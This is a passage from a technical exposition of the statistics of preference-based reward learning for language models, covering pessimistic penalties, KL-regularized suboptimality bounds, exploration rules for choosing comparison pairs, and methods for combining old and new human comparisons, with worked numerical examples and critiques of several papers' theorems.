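| Plain maximum likelihood | 95% | 0.184 | 0 |
| Per-response penalty, ν = baseline | 14% | under 0.001 | 0.223 |
| Per-response penalty, ν = reference policy's average | 95% | 0.184 | 0 |
| Whole-policy penalty, ν = reference policy's average | 50% | 0.043 | 0.086 |

The whole-policy row illustrates what Xiong and colleagues call robust improvement. If ν is the reference policy's average and π is the reference policy itself, the width in the bound is zero, so with high probability the trained policy is at least as good as the reference policy, however poor the dataset.

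If response 2's true reward is 0.8, the cautious policy in the second row gives up 0.223. It beats the plain fit only when that reward is below about 0.53. The case for pessimism is that a developer who cannot collect more data cannot find out whether the true reward is above or below that threshold. A developer who can collect more comparisons has reason to ask about the wide direction instead.

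The multiplier of 0.5 is also too small for real use. Near an even split, 900 comparisons give a standard error of about 0.07 on the estimated reward, twice the width of 0.033, so a 95% interval would need β of about 4. The theorem's formula gives about 11 with two features, L = 1, δ = 0.05 and C = 1. At β = 4, response 2 would have a penalised reward of −3.2, and the policy would in effect never produce it. The theory gives the shape of the penalty but little help with choosing β, so developers have to tune it.

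### Sharper guarantees when the data cover one good policy

If the best policy is well covered, the gap in Theorem 1 shrinks in proportion to 1/√n_off, so reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to the order of 1/ε with an algorithm close to the per-response version of GSHF. At that rate, reducing the gap from 0.02 to 0.002 takes ten times as many comparisons instead of a hundred times as many.

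The proof of Theorem 1 cancels or drops the KL terms, so its bound grows one for one with the reward error. Zhao and colleagues improve on this by using the curvature of the KL penalty to show that the gap is at most 1/η times the average squared error of the reward. The average is over the responses of some policy between the fitted one and the best one. Without pessimism, that policy is unknown, so the data must cover every policy it could be. When every estimate errs on the low side, the average is largest at the best policy, so covering that policy is enough. At η = 0.1, a typical error of 0.02 on the best policy's responses gives a gap of at most 0.004, and an error of 0.01 gives at most 0.001. An error of 0.5 gives a bound of 2.5, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1.

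Under the Bradley-Terry model, the number of comparisons needed is of order C* / (ηε), ignoring logarithmic factors. C* is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the best policy to its probability under the reference policy. With responses A, B and C, that ratio is largest for C, at 2.2 when η = 0.5 and 8.6 when η = 0.1. The lighter penalty, η = 0.1, therefore needs about 19 times as many comparisons for the same gap ε. Zhao and colleagues also prove that on some problems no algorithm can avoid the factor C*. A second measure of coverage, based on features, can replace C* in the upper bound when it is smaller. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) still lists different coverage measures in the best upper and lower bounds for numerical rewards, so the exact requirement is not settled.

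The simulations use numerical rewards and do not involve a language model. In two-option problems, the gap fell roughly in proportion to 1/n_off. In problems with linear rewards, datasets with poor coverage gave worse results than those with good coverage at every size. On a handwritten-digit image task, the difference between a uniform and a lopsided dataset shrank as the number of samples grew.

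The theorems also assume that the reference policy generated both responses in every pair, a restriction that matters more to a planner. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) makes the same assumption in its offline problem. Meta's open-source data violates it because the data came largely from StackExchange, whose answers no version of Llama wrote. The two-direction example violates it too, since a reference policy that gave response 2 half the time would not have produced 900 pairs without response 2. When the responses come from another source, the widths still apply, but C* no longer measures coverage.

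According to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), a plain fit without pessimism also reaches the 1/ε rate, but only if the data cover every policy that the learner might output or the learner uses a number of comparisons that grows exponentially in 1/η, as in the work of Wu and colleagues. If the constant in that exponent is one, the extra factor is the same exp(1/η) that limits how far a Gibbs policy can move a response's probability. Skipping pessimism is therefore reasonable under a heavy KL penalty but not under a light one.

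Another option is to change the penalty. Zhao and colleagues show that with the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large departures from the reference policy more than KL does, the plain fit reaches the 1/ε rate with no coverage condition. This again requires data from the reference policy. In the two-direction example, a policy fitted with a chi-squared penalty of the same weight would put all its probability on response 2.

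### Substitutes for the width in a neural network

For a general neural network, Xiong and colleagues call uncertainty estimation an open problem, and developers fall back on heuristics. They describe one from Coste and colleagues, who trained five reward models independently and subtracted a multiple of the variance of their scores:

r̂(x, a) = mean of the five scores − w × variance of the five scores.

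Coste and colleagues found that this greatly reduced over-optimisation, in which a policy's score on its reward model keeps rising after its true quality stops improving. It worked for both PPO and picking the best of several sampled responses.

Suppose five models give response 2 scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.4. The mean is 0.8 and the variance is 0.18. If the models all score response 1 close to 0.5, the penalty reverses the ranking only when w is above about 1.7. Variance is in squared units, so a value of β tuned for widths cannot simply replace w.

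An ensemble can also miss uncertainty, because it detects only disagreement between its models. Five linear models trained with the same regularisation towards zero would all give direction 2 a weight of zero, for lack of data. They would then have zero variance in that direction, and the method would treat the least supported response as the most certain. Using independent starting points or training on different subsets of the data reduces this risk but does not remove it.

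DPO can carry the penalty as a margin. Let a⁺ be the chosen response, a⁻ the rejected one, and Γ(x, a) the penalty β × width(φ(x, a) − ν). The loss to minimise is

−Σ log σ( η log[π(a⁺|x) / π₀(a⁺|x)] − η log[π(a⁻|x) / π₀(a⁻|x)] + Γ(x, a⁺) − Γ(x, a⁻) ).

Xiong and colleagues print this loss without its leading minus sign. Minimising the printed version would train the policy to prefer the rejected responses. The proof in their appendix maximises the same sum, which confirms that the loss needs the minus sign.

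When the chosen response is the more uncertain of the two, the margin is positive and accounts for part of the raters' preference, so the policy has to move less. Suppose the answers imply that response 2 is better than response 1 by 0.3, and keep the penalties of 0.5 and 0.017 from the example. The margin is 0.483, so the two policy terms must differ by −0.183, which gives odds of 6 to 1 for response 1, the same as GSHF. The margin makes the policy more cautious about responses with little data, but the loss has no term for a response that appears in no pair. A developer who relies on the margin should therefore check separately what the trained policy writes.

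### Checks for a dataset that is too narrow

Several checks need no new labels. The most direct one compares the trained policy's estimated improvement over the reference policy with the uncertainty of that estimate. In the example, the plain fit gives an estimated improvement of 0.086 on the training objective. The difference between the two policies' average features has width 0.45, which at β = 0.5 allows an error of 0.23. Because this possible error is larger than the estimated improvement, the estimate is no evidence that the trained policy is better.

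An eigenvalue of Σ_off close to λ, like the 1 beside the 901, marks a direction that the comparisons barely cover. With thousands of features, some such directions are inevitable, and they matter only if the trained policy's responses lie along them. To check this, a developer can sample responses from the trained policy, compute their widths, and read the prompts where the widths are largest.

Refitting the reward model from a different starting point tests whether the policy depends on extrapolation. If a second model fit the data equally well but scored response 2 at 0.2 instead of 0.8, the policy would go from favoring response 2 by 20 to 1 to favoring response 1 by 20 to 1. Agreement between two fits is weaker evidence that the policy doesn't depend on extrapolation, for the same reason that agreement within an ensemble is.

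Varying β gives a similar signal. The probability of response 2 in the example, measured from the baseline, falls from 95% at β = 0 to 50% at β = 0.31, 14% at β = 0.5 and 0.1% at β = 1. If both directions had received 900 comparisons, the two penalties would be equal, so β would make no difference.

Accuracy on a random held-out sample is a poor test of coverage, because the sample is as narrow as the data it came from. Holding out a whole source is a better test. A developer with data like Meta's could train a reward model without the StackExchange comparisons, test it on them, and repeat this for each of the other sources. If accuracy on an omitted source is close to 50%, the reward model has not learned anything that carries over to that source, and it may do no better on a newly trained policy's responses.

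## Choosing which responses to compare in the next round

In the two-direction example, the old dataset cannot show whether response 2 is better than response 1, however it is fitted, because no rater has judged response 2. New comparisons can show this if they include response 2. Xiong and colleagues turn this idea into a rule for choosing pairs in an online version of their GSHF algorithm.

### Two policies with different jobs

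Online GSHF follows the batch hybrid protocol described earlier and specifies how to choose the two policies for each round. The main agent is the Gibbs policy for the reward fitted by maximum likelihood to all comparisons so far, without pessimism. The paper calls the opponent the enhancer.

The algorithm has two ways of choosing the enhancer. Option I uses the reference policy and suits a developer whose offline dataset already has good coverage. Option II picks the policy that raters' answers so far say least about, relative to the main agent. Write φ(x, π) for the average feature vector of π's responses to prompt x, and π₁ for the main agent. The enhancer is then the policy π with the largest total

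Σᵢ width(φ(xᵢ, π) − φ(xᵢ, π₁)),

subject to a limit on how far it may stray:

η · Σᵢ KL(π ‖ π₁) ≤ β · Σᵢ width(φ(xᵢ, π) − φ(xᵢ, π₁)).

Both sums run over the round's prompts. The left side is the penalty for moving away from the main agent, and the right side measures the information gained. In the printed algorithm, the matrix used to compute these widths includes only new comparisons, so a developer with an offline dataset should add that dataset's comparisons to the matrix.

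Option I comes with a guarantee that depends on the old data. After enough rounds, at least one main agent has a suboptimality gap of at most the order of

√(d / (κ²m)) + β · width(E_opt[φ] − E_ref[φ]),

where E_ref averages over the reference policy's responses and the width uses old and new comparisons together. Larger rounds shrink the square root. The width shrinks as comparisons accumulate, and Xiong and colleagues expect the new ones to be especially useful here. Each new pair sets the main agent against the reference policy, and as the main agent approaches the best policy, these pairs increasingly measure the difference that the bound depends on.

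### Why the limit never shuts out the best policy

A limit on exploration could exclude the very policy that the developer is looking for. The one in Option II does not, and the reason follows from the split of the suboptimality gap in the previous section. With true weights θ* and fitted weights θ̂, the gap of the main agent is

J(π_opt) − J(π₁) = (θ* − θ̂) · (E_opt[φ] − E₁[φ]) − η · KL(π_opt ‖ π₁),

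where E₁ averages over the main agent's responses. The gap cannot be negative, because π_opt is the best policy. Moving the KL term to the other side and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

η · KL(π_opt ‖ π₁) ≤ (θ* − θ̂) · (E_opt[φ] − E₁[φ]) ≤ β · width(E_opt[φ] − E₁[φ]).

The best policy, π_opt, satisfies this limit whenever the fitted weights are as close to the true weights as β allows. Xiong and colleagues call the policies that satisfy the limit the confidence set, and they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ this set contains π_opt in every round.

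The same inequality shows why a maximally uncertain opponent is useful. The main agent's gap is at most β times the width between it and π_opt. The enhancer has the largest width in a set that includes π_opt, so the gap is also at most β times the enhancer's width. A small width therefore means the main agent is already good. If the width is large, the round's comparisons will reduce it, and only a limited number of rounds can have a large width. This argument doesn't require an offline dataset, but the number of rounds grows with the number of features.

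### The two-direction example, continued

In the plain fit from before, the rewards are 0.5 for response 1 and 0.8 for response 2, η = 0.1, β = 0.5, and the reference policy gives each response half the time. The main agent gives response 2 about 95% of the time. The most uncertain opponent is a policy that always gives response 1. Its KL divergence from the main agent is 3.05 nats, so η times the divergence is 0.305, which is less than β times the width, 0.477. The opponent is therefore within the limit, and about 95% of the pairs compare response 2 with response 1.

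Ninety-nine comparisons of response 2 with the baseline would raise its entry in the covariance matrix from 1 to 100 and cut its width from 1 to 0.1. Comparing it with response 1 instead works almost as well, leaving a width of 0.105, because the 900 old comparisons have already measured response 1's reward. A width of 0.1 still means a standard error of about 0.2 on the reward. That is enough to distinguish a true reward of 0.3 from 0.8, but not reliably 0.3 from 0.5.

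Option II also works when the fit happens to make response 2 look poor. If the plain estimate for response 2 were 0.2, the main agent would choose it only 5% of the time, but the enhancer would choose it nearly always, so about 95% of the pairs would again include it.

Exploration then decreases on its own. Suppose that after 99 comparisons between the two responses, the estimate for response 2 is 0.3. The main agent gives response 2 12% of the time, and the limit lets the enhancer raise that to at most about 25%. With β = 4, which is closer to what a 95% interval would require, the limit would not yet restrict the enhancer, which would still always give response 2.

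### The same question a thousand times

An algorithm that updates after every comparison can move on as soon as it has measured one direction well. In a round of m comparisons, a rule that uses only the widths at the start will measure the same direction m times. Suppose response 2 has width 1, and response 3 has width 0.71 because it has already been compared once with the baseline. A rule that always compares the most uncertain response with the baseline would use a whole round of 1,000 comparisons on response 2, reducing its width to 0.03 and leaving response 3 at 0.71.

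The covariance matrix depends only on the pairs, so the developer can avoid this by updating the matrix while planning the round, before any answers arrive. The developer generates candidate pairs, adds the one with the largest width to the round, updates the matrix, recomputes the widths and repeats until the round is full. In the example, this splits the 1,000 comparisons almost evenly and brings both widths to about 0.045. GSHF instead keeps its matrix fixed for the whole round.

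It relies on randomness instead. Prompts differ from pair to pair and both responses are sampled, so a round rarely repeats a comparison exactly. However, the objective in Option II does not encourage varied responses to the same prompt. It measures the width of the policy's average features, which can never exceed the width of the most uncertain response in the mix. For example, a policy that gave responses 2 and 3 equally often would have a width of 0.61 from the baseline, compared with 1 for always giving response 2. Any variety within a prompt comes from the main agent and from the KL limit on the enhancer.

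The proof accounts for this repetition by dividing the sum over comparisons by m, so a round of 5,000 identical pairs adds no more to the matrix than a single comparison would. Larger rounds make the estimates more precise, but more rounds are still needed when many directions remain uncertain.

Even with careful planning, we also can't know the raters' answers in advance. If response 2's true reward is −1, raters will prefer the baseline 73% of the time, and 100 comparisons would be enough to rule out response 2. A round of 1,000 comparisons devoted to it would waste the other 900.

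### Opposite signs for collecting and releasing

Pessimism subtracts β × width from the estimated reward. Optimism adds it. In the example, with widths measured from the baseline, the choice of sign matters more than the estimate does:

| Estimate for response 2 | Reward used | Response 1 | Response 2 | Odds under the Gibbs policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | plain | 0.500 | 0.8 | 20 to 1 for response 2 |
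| 0.8 | pessimistic | 0.483 | 0.3 | 6 to 1 for response 1 |
| 0.8 | optimistic | 0.517 | 1.3 | 2,500 to 1 for response 2 |
| 0.2 | plain | 0.500 | 0.2 | 20 to 1 for response 1 |
| 0.2 | pessimistic | 0.483 | −0.3 | 2,500 to 1 for response 1 |
| 0.2 | optimistic | 0.517 | 0.7 | 6 to 1 for response 2 |

A developer who collected data with the pessimistic policy would rarely ask raters about response 2, so the policy would remain uncertain about it and keep avoiding it. Releasing the optimistic policy would give users a response that no rater had judged. It therefore makes sense to use optimism while raters are still answering and pessimism once they have finished. GSHF's main agent uses neither optimism nor pessimism, so a developer who follows it can apply the offline penalty to the pooled data after the last round.

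Widths are hard to compute for a large neural network. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, get both behaviours without them by adding one term to the reward fit. Their method, VPO, chooses the reward function r that minimises

loss(r) − s · α · J*(r).

Here loss(r) is the usual negative log-likelihood of the raters' answers, α sets the strength of the new term, and J*(r) is the highest value of the training objective that any policy could reach if r were the true reward. The sign s is +1 when the developer can collect more comparisons and −1 when the dataset is fixed.

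In the example, changing response 1's reward would contradict 900 comparisons and increase the loss. Changing response 2's reward has no such effect, because no comparison involves it. The fit therefore raises response 2's reward when s = +1 and lowers it when s = −1. The data don't limit this change, so its size depends on α and the permitted range of rewards.

Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so the fit could also raise J* by adding a constant to every reward. VPO prevents this by requiring the average reward under a fixed calibration policy to be zero. The choice of calibration policy matters, much as the choice of ν did for the pessimistic penalty. If the baseline's reward is set to zero, the two signs work as just described. The result changes if the average reward under the reference policy is set to zero instead and the rewards of all three responses can vary freely.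 With s = −1, the fit then gives responses 1 and 2 equal rewards and leaves the reference policy unchanged. With s = +1, any large difference between those two rewards raises J*, including one that favours response 1.

VPO can also train the policy directly. For a Gibbs policy, r(x, a) − η log(π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)) has the same value for every response to a prompt. Averaging it over the calibration policy's responses removes the reward, which leaves

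J*(r) = −η · E_cal[log(π(a | x) / π₀(a | x))].

Training then adds the term s · α · η · E_cal[log π(a | x)] to the DPO loss. This term pushes the policy away from the calibration responses during collection and towards them in offline training. Cen and colleagues prove that the offline version is equivalent to choosing the policy with the best worst-case value over all rewards that fit the data nearly as well as the best-fitting reward.

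With linear rewards, the online version has regret of order √N, and the offline version has a gap of order 1/√n_off if coverage is adequate. The online bound also includes a factor of exp(2L + L/η), where L bounds the reward parameters. This factor is about 160,000 for L = 1 and η = 0.1, so the theorem establishes the rate but gives little information about regret at realistic budgets.

The experiments test the two signs separately. For the offline sign, Cen and colleagues trained three language models on multiple-choice science questions, pairing each correct answer with three wrong ones. DPO's accuracy fell after about 1,000 training steps, while VPO's held steady. Because the questions have known right answers, they are a good test of over-training but a poor substitute for human judgement.

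In a summarisation experiment with an AI labeller, VPO with the optimistic sign had a win rate that fluctuated more than online DPO's but ended higher, and the larger of two exploration weights did better. A second experiment, which resembles a schedule in rounds, split about 61,000 prompts into four parts and ran DPO on one, then three rounds of VPO on the others, with a small preference model as the labeller. The DPO scores come from another group's results.

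| Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 20.5% | 22.1% | 22.2% |
| VPO | 22.5% | 21.8% | 22.2% |

The benchmark has 805 prompts, so a score near 22% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. VPO's lead after one round may be real, and exploration should produce an early lead, but these scores are not enough to confirm it. By the third round, the difference was gone.

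### Simpler ways to choose the opponent

Most developers who explore use a substitute for the uncertainty calculation that takes less computation. Xiong and colleagues reduce Option II to a rule of thumb: make the enhancer's responses as different as possible from the main agent's while keeping the KL divergence moderate. They interpret Anthropic's use of snapshots from different points in training and Meta's changes to the sampling temperature, both described earlier, as applications of this rule.

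They also suggest best-of-n sampling, in which the main agent writes n responses and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one to serve as the opponent. The divergence this creates is easy to calculate. If u is the rank of a response among all the main agent's possible responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, the best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ where a single sample has density 1. The average logarithm of that ratio is

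log n − (n − 1)/n.

This divergence is 0.19 nats for n = 2, 1.20 for n = 8 and 3.17 for n = 64, and ties between responses only make it smaller. At η = 0.1, the best of eight therefore comes to at most 0.12 on the scale of Option II's limit. Pairing two unrelated models can give a much larger divergence. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured an average of 456 nats between two of Google's Gemma models, with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters.

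However, a moderate divergence does not make the comparison informative. Best-of-n picks the responses that the current reward model rates highest, regardless of how uncertain those ratings are. In the two-direction example, the rules differ widely in how often they compare response 2 with response 1, and these shares are the same whether the plain estimate for response 2 is 0.8 or 0.2.

| Source of the two responses | Pairs that compare response 1 with response 2 |
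|---|---|
| Main agent and its best of eight | 5% |
| Main agent twice | 9% |
| Best and worst of eight from the main agent | 32% |
| Main agent and reference policy (Option I) | 50% |
| Main agent and most uncertain policy (Option II) | 95% |

Best of eight comes last because it nearly always returns the main agent's favourite response. Pairing the best with the worst, as Dong and colleagues did, is much better, since one unusual response among the eight is enough to make the pair wide. The ranking could change with real language models, because a model rarely produces the same response twice. The example still shows that a planner should measure a round's variety by the widths of its pairs, or at least by how different the responses are, and not by how many responses were sampled.

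In their larger experiment, Xiong and colleagues used best-of-8 as the exploration rule for a 7-billion-parameter model, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller. They ran three rounds, each time training with DPO on all the data collected so far. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose each round and reached 24.2%, well above offline DPO. The result supports collecting new comparisons, but it doesn't show how much best-of-8 contributed because they did not run the same schedule with two ordinary samples per prompt.

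### The argument that no exploration is needed

Wu and colleagues argue that none of this is needed when the objective includes a KL penalty. Their greedy sampling draws one response from the Gibbs policy for the plain fitted reward and the other from the reference policy, then refits the reward after each preference label. This is Option I with m = 1 and no offline dataset, yet its regret grows only logarithmically in N. They prove the same order of regret for preferences that do not come from a reward function and may be cyclic.

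The proof relies on the limit described earlier, that the Gibbs policy makes a response at most exp(1/η) times as likely as the reference policy does. Responses from the reference policy therefore already cover every candidate for the best policy to some degree. As in the offline results, the penalty also makes the gap depend on the squared error of the reward. Summed over the comparisons, squared errors grow like log N, compared with √N for unsquared errors.

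However, the bound includes a factor of exp(1/η), which is about 22,000 at η = 0.1. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret over N comparisons is at most roughly N anyway, so the bound would become informative only beyond about 280,000 comparisons, even if all its other constants were 1.

To see where this factor comes from, suppose that the reference policy gives one excellent response with probability 0.0001, and that this response has reward 1 while all others have reward 0. At η = 0.5 the best policy gives it less than 0.1% of the time, so missing it matters little. At η = 0.1 the best policy gives it 69% of the time, but the reference policy produces it only about once in 10,000 samples. Greedy sampling could run for several rounds without showing it to a rater. An exploration bonus helps only if the response can be recognized as unusual from its features before anyone has judged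 it.

Wu and colleagues tested the theory in simulations with six options and η = 1, where the factor is only 2.7. Regret was slightly higher under greedy sampling than under two levels of optimism, but it grew at nearly the same rate. This is useful evidence about heavy penalties, but it does not apply to η = 0.1, the value Dong and colleagues used with a language model.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, gives a stronger result for a narrower goal. Regret here counts only the shortfall of the response that the fitted reward ranks highest, not the rest of the policy. In greedy learning, both responses come from the current policy and the learner refits after every answer. Its total regret stays below a constant however many comparisons the developer collects. Because the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference, its comparisons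 continue to reveal errors in the reward. The chance of still ranking the wrong response first falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so the sum of those chances is finite.

This requires the true reward to belong to the class that the learner fits, and that class to be compact, which roughly means that finitely many rewards can approximate all the others. It also requires the best response to each prompt to beat all the others by at least a fixed margin under every reward in the class. Language models produce many answers that differ only in wording, and two equally good phrasings of the best answer violate this condition. Kang interprets the margin as a separation between responses that users could reliably tell apart, which is plausible for some tasks but hard to verify for most.

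The constant is also sensitive to η. If rewards, measured from their average under the reference policy, lie between −1 and 1, the penalty multiplies the exponential rate by exp(−8/η). This reduces the guaranteed rate by a factor of about 3,000 at η = 1 and about 5.5 × 10³⁴ at η = 0.1.

Kang's simulation results were far better than that guarantee. With six options and η between 0.33 and 1, the top-ranked response was almost always correct within 100 comparisons. However, the search had selected the test problem for having a clear best option for every context, and the paper acknowledges that the class of fitted rewards did not meet the margin condition. The results are somewhat encouraging for a developer who uses the reward model to pick the best of several samples. A developer who releases the sampled policy itself needs the whole distribution to be right, which the guarantee does not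 cover.

Neither result covers large rounds, because both algorithms refit after every answer. They still support starting with the reference policy as the opponent, which requires no extra computation, and reserving explicit exploration for light penalties and for good responses that the reference policy rarely produces. Anthropic's 2022 assistant had an extremely light penalty of 0.001. For rewards between 0 and 1, the limit on how far the policy could move would have been exp(1,000), which is too large to have any practical effect.

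## Combining old comparisons with new ones

After the first round of answers, the developer has old and new comparisons, which often differ greatly in number and age. The simplest way to combine them is to pool everything and refit, as Anthropic did each week. The developer can instead draw a fixed number of old pairs for each refit, or summarize the old dataset as a prior and update it with the new answers. In the earlier example of a million old comparisons and a first round of 5,000, drawing only 5,000 old pairs raises the new answers' share of the data from about 0.5% to 50%.

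### Pooling everything

The online GSHF algorithm of Xiong and colleagues pools all the data. Their Theorem 2 covers the version that uses the reference policy as the opponent. It sets the number of rounds B to the smallest whole number above 1 that satisfies B ≥ d log B, where d is the number of features. This gives about 36 rounds for 10 features and 650 for 100. With high probability, the main agent from at least one round then has a small suboptimality gap.

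The theorem has two halves. The first is the bound given earlier, which measures the width between the best policy and the reference policy on old and new comparisons together. The second uses the old data alone, under a coverage assumption. For some exponent p between 0 and 1 and some constant C_cov,

N^(1−p) · width_off(E_opt[φ] − E_ref[φ]) ≤ C_cov,

where width_off is the uncertainty width computed from the offline dataset. The gap is then at most of the order of

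√(d² / (κ²m)) + β · N^(p−1) · C_cov.

To interpret p, Xiong and colleagues write z for the feature difference E_opt[φ] − E_ref[φ]. They assume that the old data's coverage of z grows at least in proportion to n_off, so that Σ_off is at least L²I + c · n_off · zzᵀ for some fixed c > 0. If n_off is about equal to N, p is about one half and the last term shrinks as 1/√N. They consider n_off ≈ N realistic because Llama 2 had similar numbers of old and new comparisons.

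Substituting the formula for p into the bound turns the last term into β · √(d / (c · n_off)), which does not depend on N. The theorem requires n_off to be comparable to N because its second half does not account for what the new comparisons cover. If n_off stays at 1,000 while N grows from 1,000 to 100,000, the term does not change, whereas a term of order 1/√N would fall tenfold.

Pooling a small old dataset is still reasonable despite this limitation of the bound. In the two-direction example, the old comparisons contain no information about response 2, so no positive c exists. If response 2's true reward is 0.8, the width between the best policy and the reference policy is 0.45 on the old data. A round of 1,000 pairs from the main agent and the reference policy includes about 500 comparisons between the two responses, which reduce the pooled width to 0.02. Only the first half of the theorem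 reflects that improvement.

Even a million old comparisons would not reduce the first term, because the only sample size it depends on is the round size m. With 100 features, κ = 0.2 and rounds of 5,000, this term is 0.71 in the first half of the theorem and 7.1 in the second, before any constants, while rewards lie between 0 and 1. The theorem supports pooling in principle, but a planner cannot use it to predict how good the resulting policy will be.

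### Drawing a set number of old pairs

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, control the weight of the old data directly. Their algorithm, HPO, starts from the reference policy and repeats these steps for each of N new comparisons:

1. Draw a prompt, sample one response from the current policy and one from a sampling policy, and ask a rater to compare them.
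2. Add the answer to the new comparisons.
3. Draw g pairs at random, with replacement, from the offline dataset. (The paper writes γ for g.)
4. Draw t + g responses from the sampling policy, where t is the number of new comparisons so far.
5. Make the next policy the one that minimises

   α Σ log π(a | x) − Σ log σ( η log[π(a⁺ | x) / π₀(a⁺ | x)] − η log[π(a⁻ | x) / π₀(a⁻ | x)] ),

   where the first sum runs over the responses from step 4 and the second over all the new comparisons and the g old ones.
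6. Rebuild the sampling policy from the policies so far, for example as an even mixture of them.

The first sum pushes the policy away from responses that the sampling policy already produces, much as VPO does during collection, and α sets the strength of this push. The second sum is the DPO loss. With g = 0, HPO becomes XPO, an earlier algorithm that uses only new comparisons. HPO returns the policy with the highest value of J, which in practice means using a validation set to choose the policy.

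At step t, the old pairs make up g / (g + t) of the comparisons in the loss. If g = N, their share falls from nearly 100% to one half. Bose and colleagues warn that a large g ties the policy to the old data and may hinder exploration, while a small g wastes information in the old data. They advise choosing g in proportion to N.

Theorem 1 assumes that the class of policies Π contains the best one, that no policy's log-probability for a response differs from the reference policy's by more than V/η, and that rewards lie between 0 and R. With a suitable α, the gap is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of the order of

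(V + R) · exp(2R) · √( (1 + g/N) · S · log(|Π|N/δ) · log N / N ).

S measures how much is left to explore. Each step contributes the squared average error that a policy's implied reward makes on the next pair, divided by its total squared error on the pairs already seen, including the g old ones. S is the largest sum that any sequence of policies could produce. Old comparisons increase the denominators and so reduce S. (The printed definition also multiplies the old data's contribution by t − 1, but the proof counts it once.)

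For linear rewards, S has an explicit bound. Let Λ be the average of zzᵀ over the old comparisons, with V²/g added to each diagonal entry, and let λ₁ to λ_d be its eigenvalues. Then

S ≤ 2 Σᵢ log(1 + 4N / (g · λᵢ)).

Bose and colleagues define d_hyb as the number of eigenvalues of order 1/N or smaller, which are the directions that the old data leave unexplored. (A second definition, printed beside it in terms of norms, would pick out unusually well-covered directions instead, so it cannot be the intended one.) Theorem 4 says that with g of the same order as N, the gap is at most of the order of

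R · exp(2R) · √(d · d_hyb / N),

ignoring logarithmic factors. If the old data left only 50 of 1,000 directions unexplored, the same gap would take a twentieth of the new comparisons. The old data do not have to include good responses, because comparisons between poor ones can still measure features that the good ones share. In the two-direction example, d is 2 and d_hyb is 1.

### Why the proof falls short of that rate

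The proof of Theorem 4 drops the well-covered directions from the sum, but their terms are not negligible when g is about N, because each one still contributes log(1 + 4/λᵢ). Feature differences have length at most 2, so the eigenvalues of the average matrix sum to at most 4 and average at most 4/d. With d = 100 features, the terms average at least 4.6, compared with 10.6 for a completely unexplored direction when N = 10,000 and V = 1.

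In that example, even a perfectly balanced old dataset reduces the bound on S by a factor of only 2.3, and the factor 1 + g/N offsets most of this reduction. The guaranteed gap is 7% smaller than with no old data at g = N, and 16% smaller at the best value of g, about a fifth of N. Yet every eigenvalue of the balanced dataset is far above 1/N, so d_hyb is zero and Theorem 4 would guarantee a gap of zero. The argument as printed supports only an improvement in the logarithmic factors.

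Another problem is that these bounds do not depend on n_off. Under the lemma behind Theorem 1, the fitted policy's error shrinks in proportion to 1 / (g + t − 1), whatever the size of the dataset that supplies the g draws. Suppose the old dataset has 100 comparisons and g is 10,000. The lemma treats the draws as 10,000 independent answers, although they are 100 answers repeated about 100 times each. Allowing for repeats, g draws carry about as much evidence as n_off · g / (n_off + g) separate comparisons, or 99 in this case.

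The definition of d_hyb has the same defect because it averages over the old data. If a single comparison of response 2 with the baseline is added to the 900 comparisons of response 1, direction 2 has an average eigenvalue of about 0.0011. When N is 10,000, that is eleven times 1/N, so the direction plausibly counts as explored, although its width is still 0.71. A planner would do better to use the total information in Σ_off. An online learner that spreads N comparisons evenly over d directions gives each about N/d, so if a direction's eigenvalue in Σ_off is at least N/d, the old data already provide about as much information on it as the online learner would collect, or more.

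### Whether hybrid learning beats both lower bounds

Bose and colleagues also prove that any learner with only n old comparisons has a gap of at least order √(d²/n) on some problem. For any learner with only N new comparisons, the bound is of order √(d²/N). They conclude that HPO is provably better than either kind of learner whenever d_hyb is substantially smaller than d.

Even if Theorem 4 held, measuring HPO against its rivals would favour HPO, because it has both the old and the new comparisons while each rival has only one set. A purely online learner with the same total number of comparisons would face a worst case of √(d² / (N + n_off)). HPO's bound would be lower only if d_hyb were below d · N / (N + n_off). With equal amounts of old and new data, the old data must then cover more than half of the directions. With ten times as much old data as new, they must cover more than ten elevenths.

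The lower bounds are also worst cases, and a problem that is hard for an offline learner may not be one where the old data leave few directions unexplored. The proof derives the bounds from problems with no KL penalty. With a fixed penalty, the average gap eventually falls faster than 1/√N, which follows from the logarithmic regret that Wu and colleagues proved. The paper proves no lower bound for learners who have both sources, which it would need to support the abstract's claim that HPO's bound is optimal.

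### The simulation

Bose and colleagues tested HPO without training a language model. Their test problem had 500 possible responses and a reward linear in 100 features, which a fixed random neural network computed from the prompt and response. Each prompt was a pair of random numbers. The 500 offline pairs came from the reference policy, and g was also 500. The algorithm collected new comparisons in groups of five.

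HPO's regret grew more slowly than that of the purely online methods, DPO and VPO, and HPO had a smaller gap than all the online and offline baselines. Each online method received 500 extra new comparisons to match the size of HPO's offline dataset. Training on the 500 offline pairs alone gave poor policies, so the result supports the idea that a dataset too weak to train on alone can still speed up later learning.

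No baseline simply added the 500 old pairs to the new ones, so the results don't show that drawing is better than pooling. By the formula above, 500 draws with replacement from 500 pairs provide only about as much evidence as 250 pairs, so pooling could well have done better. The old pairs also came from the same simulated rater and prompts as the new ones, which removes most of the reasons for limiting their weight.

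### Turning the old data into a prior

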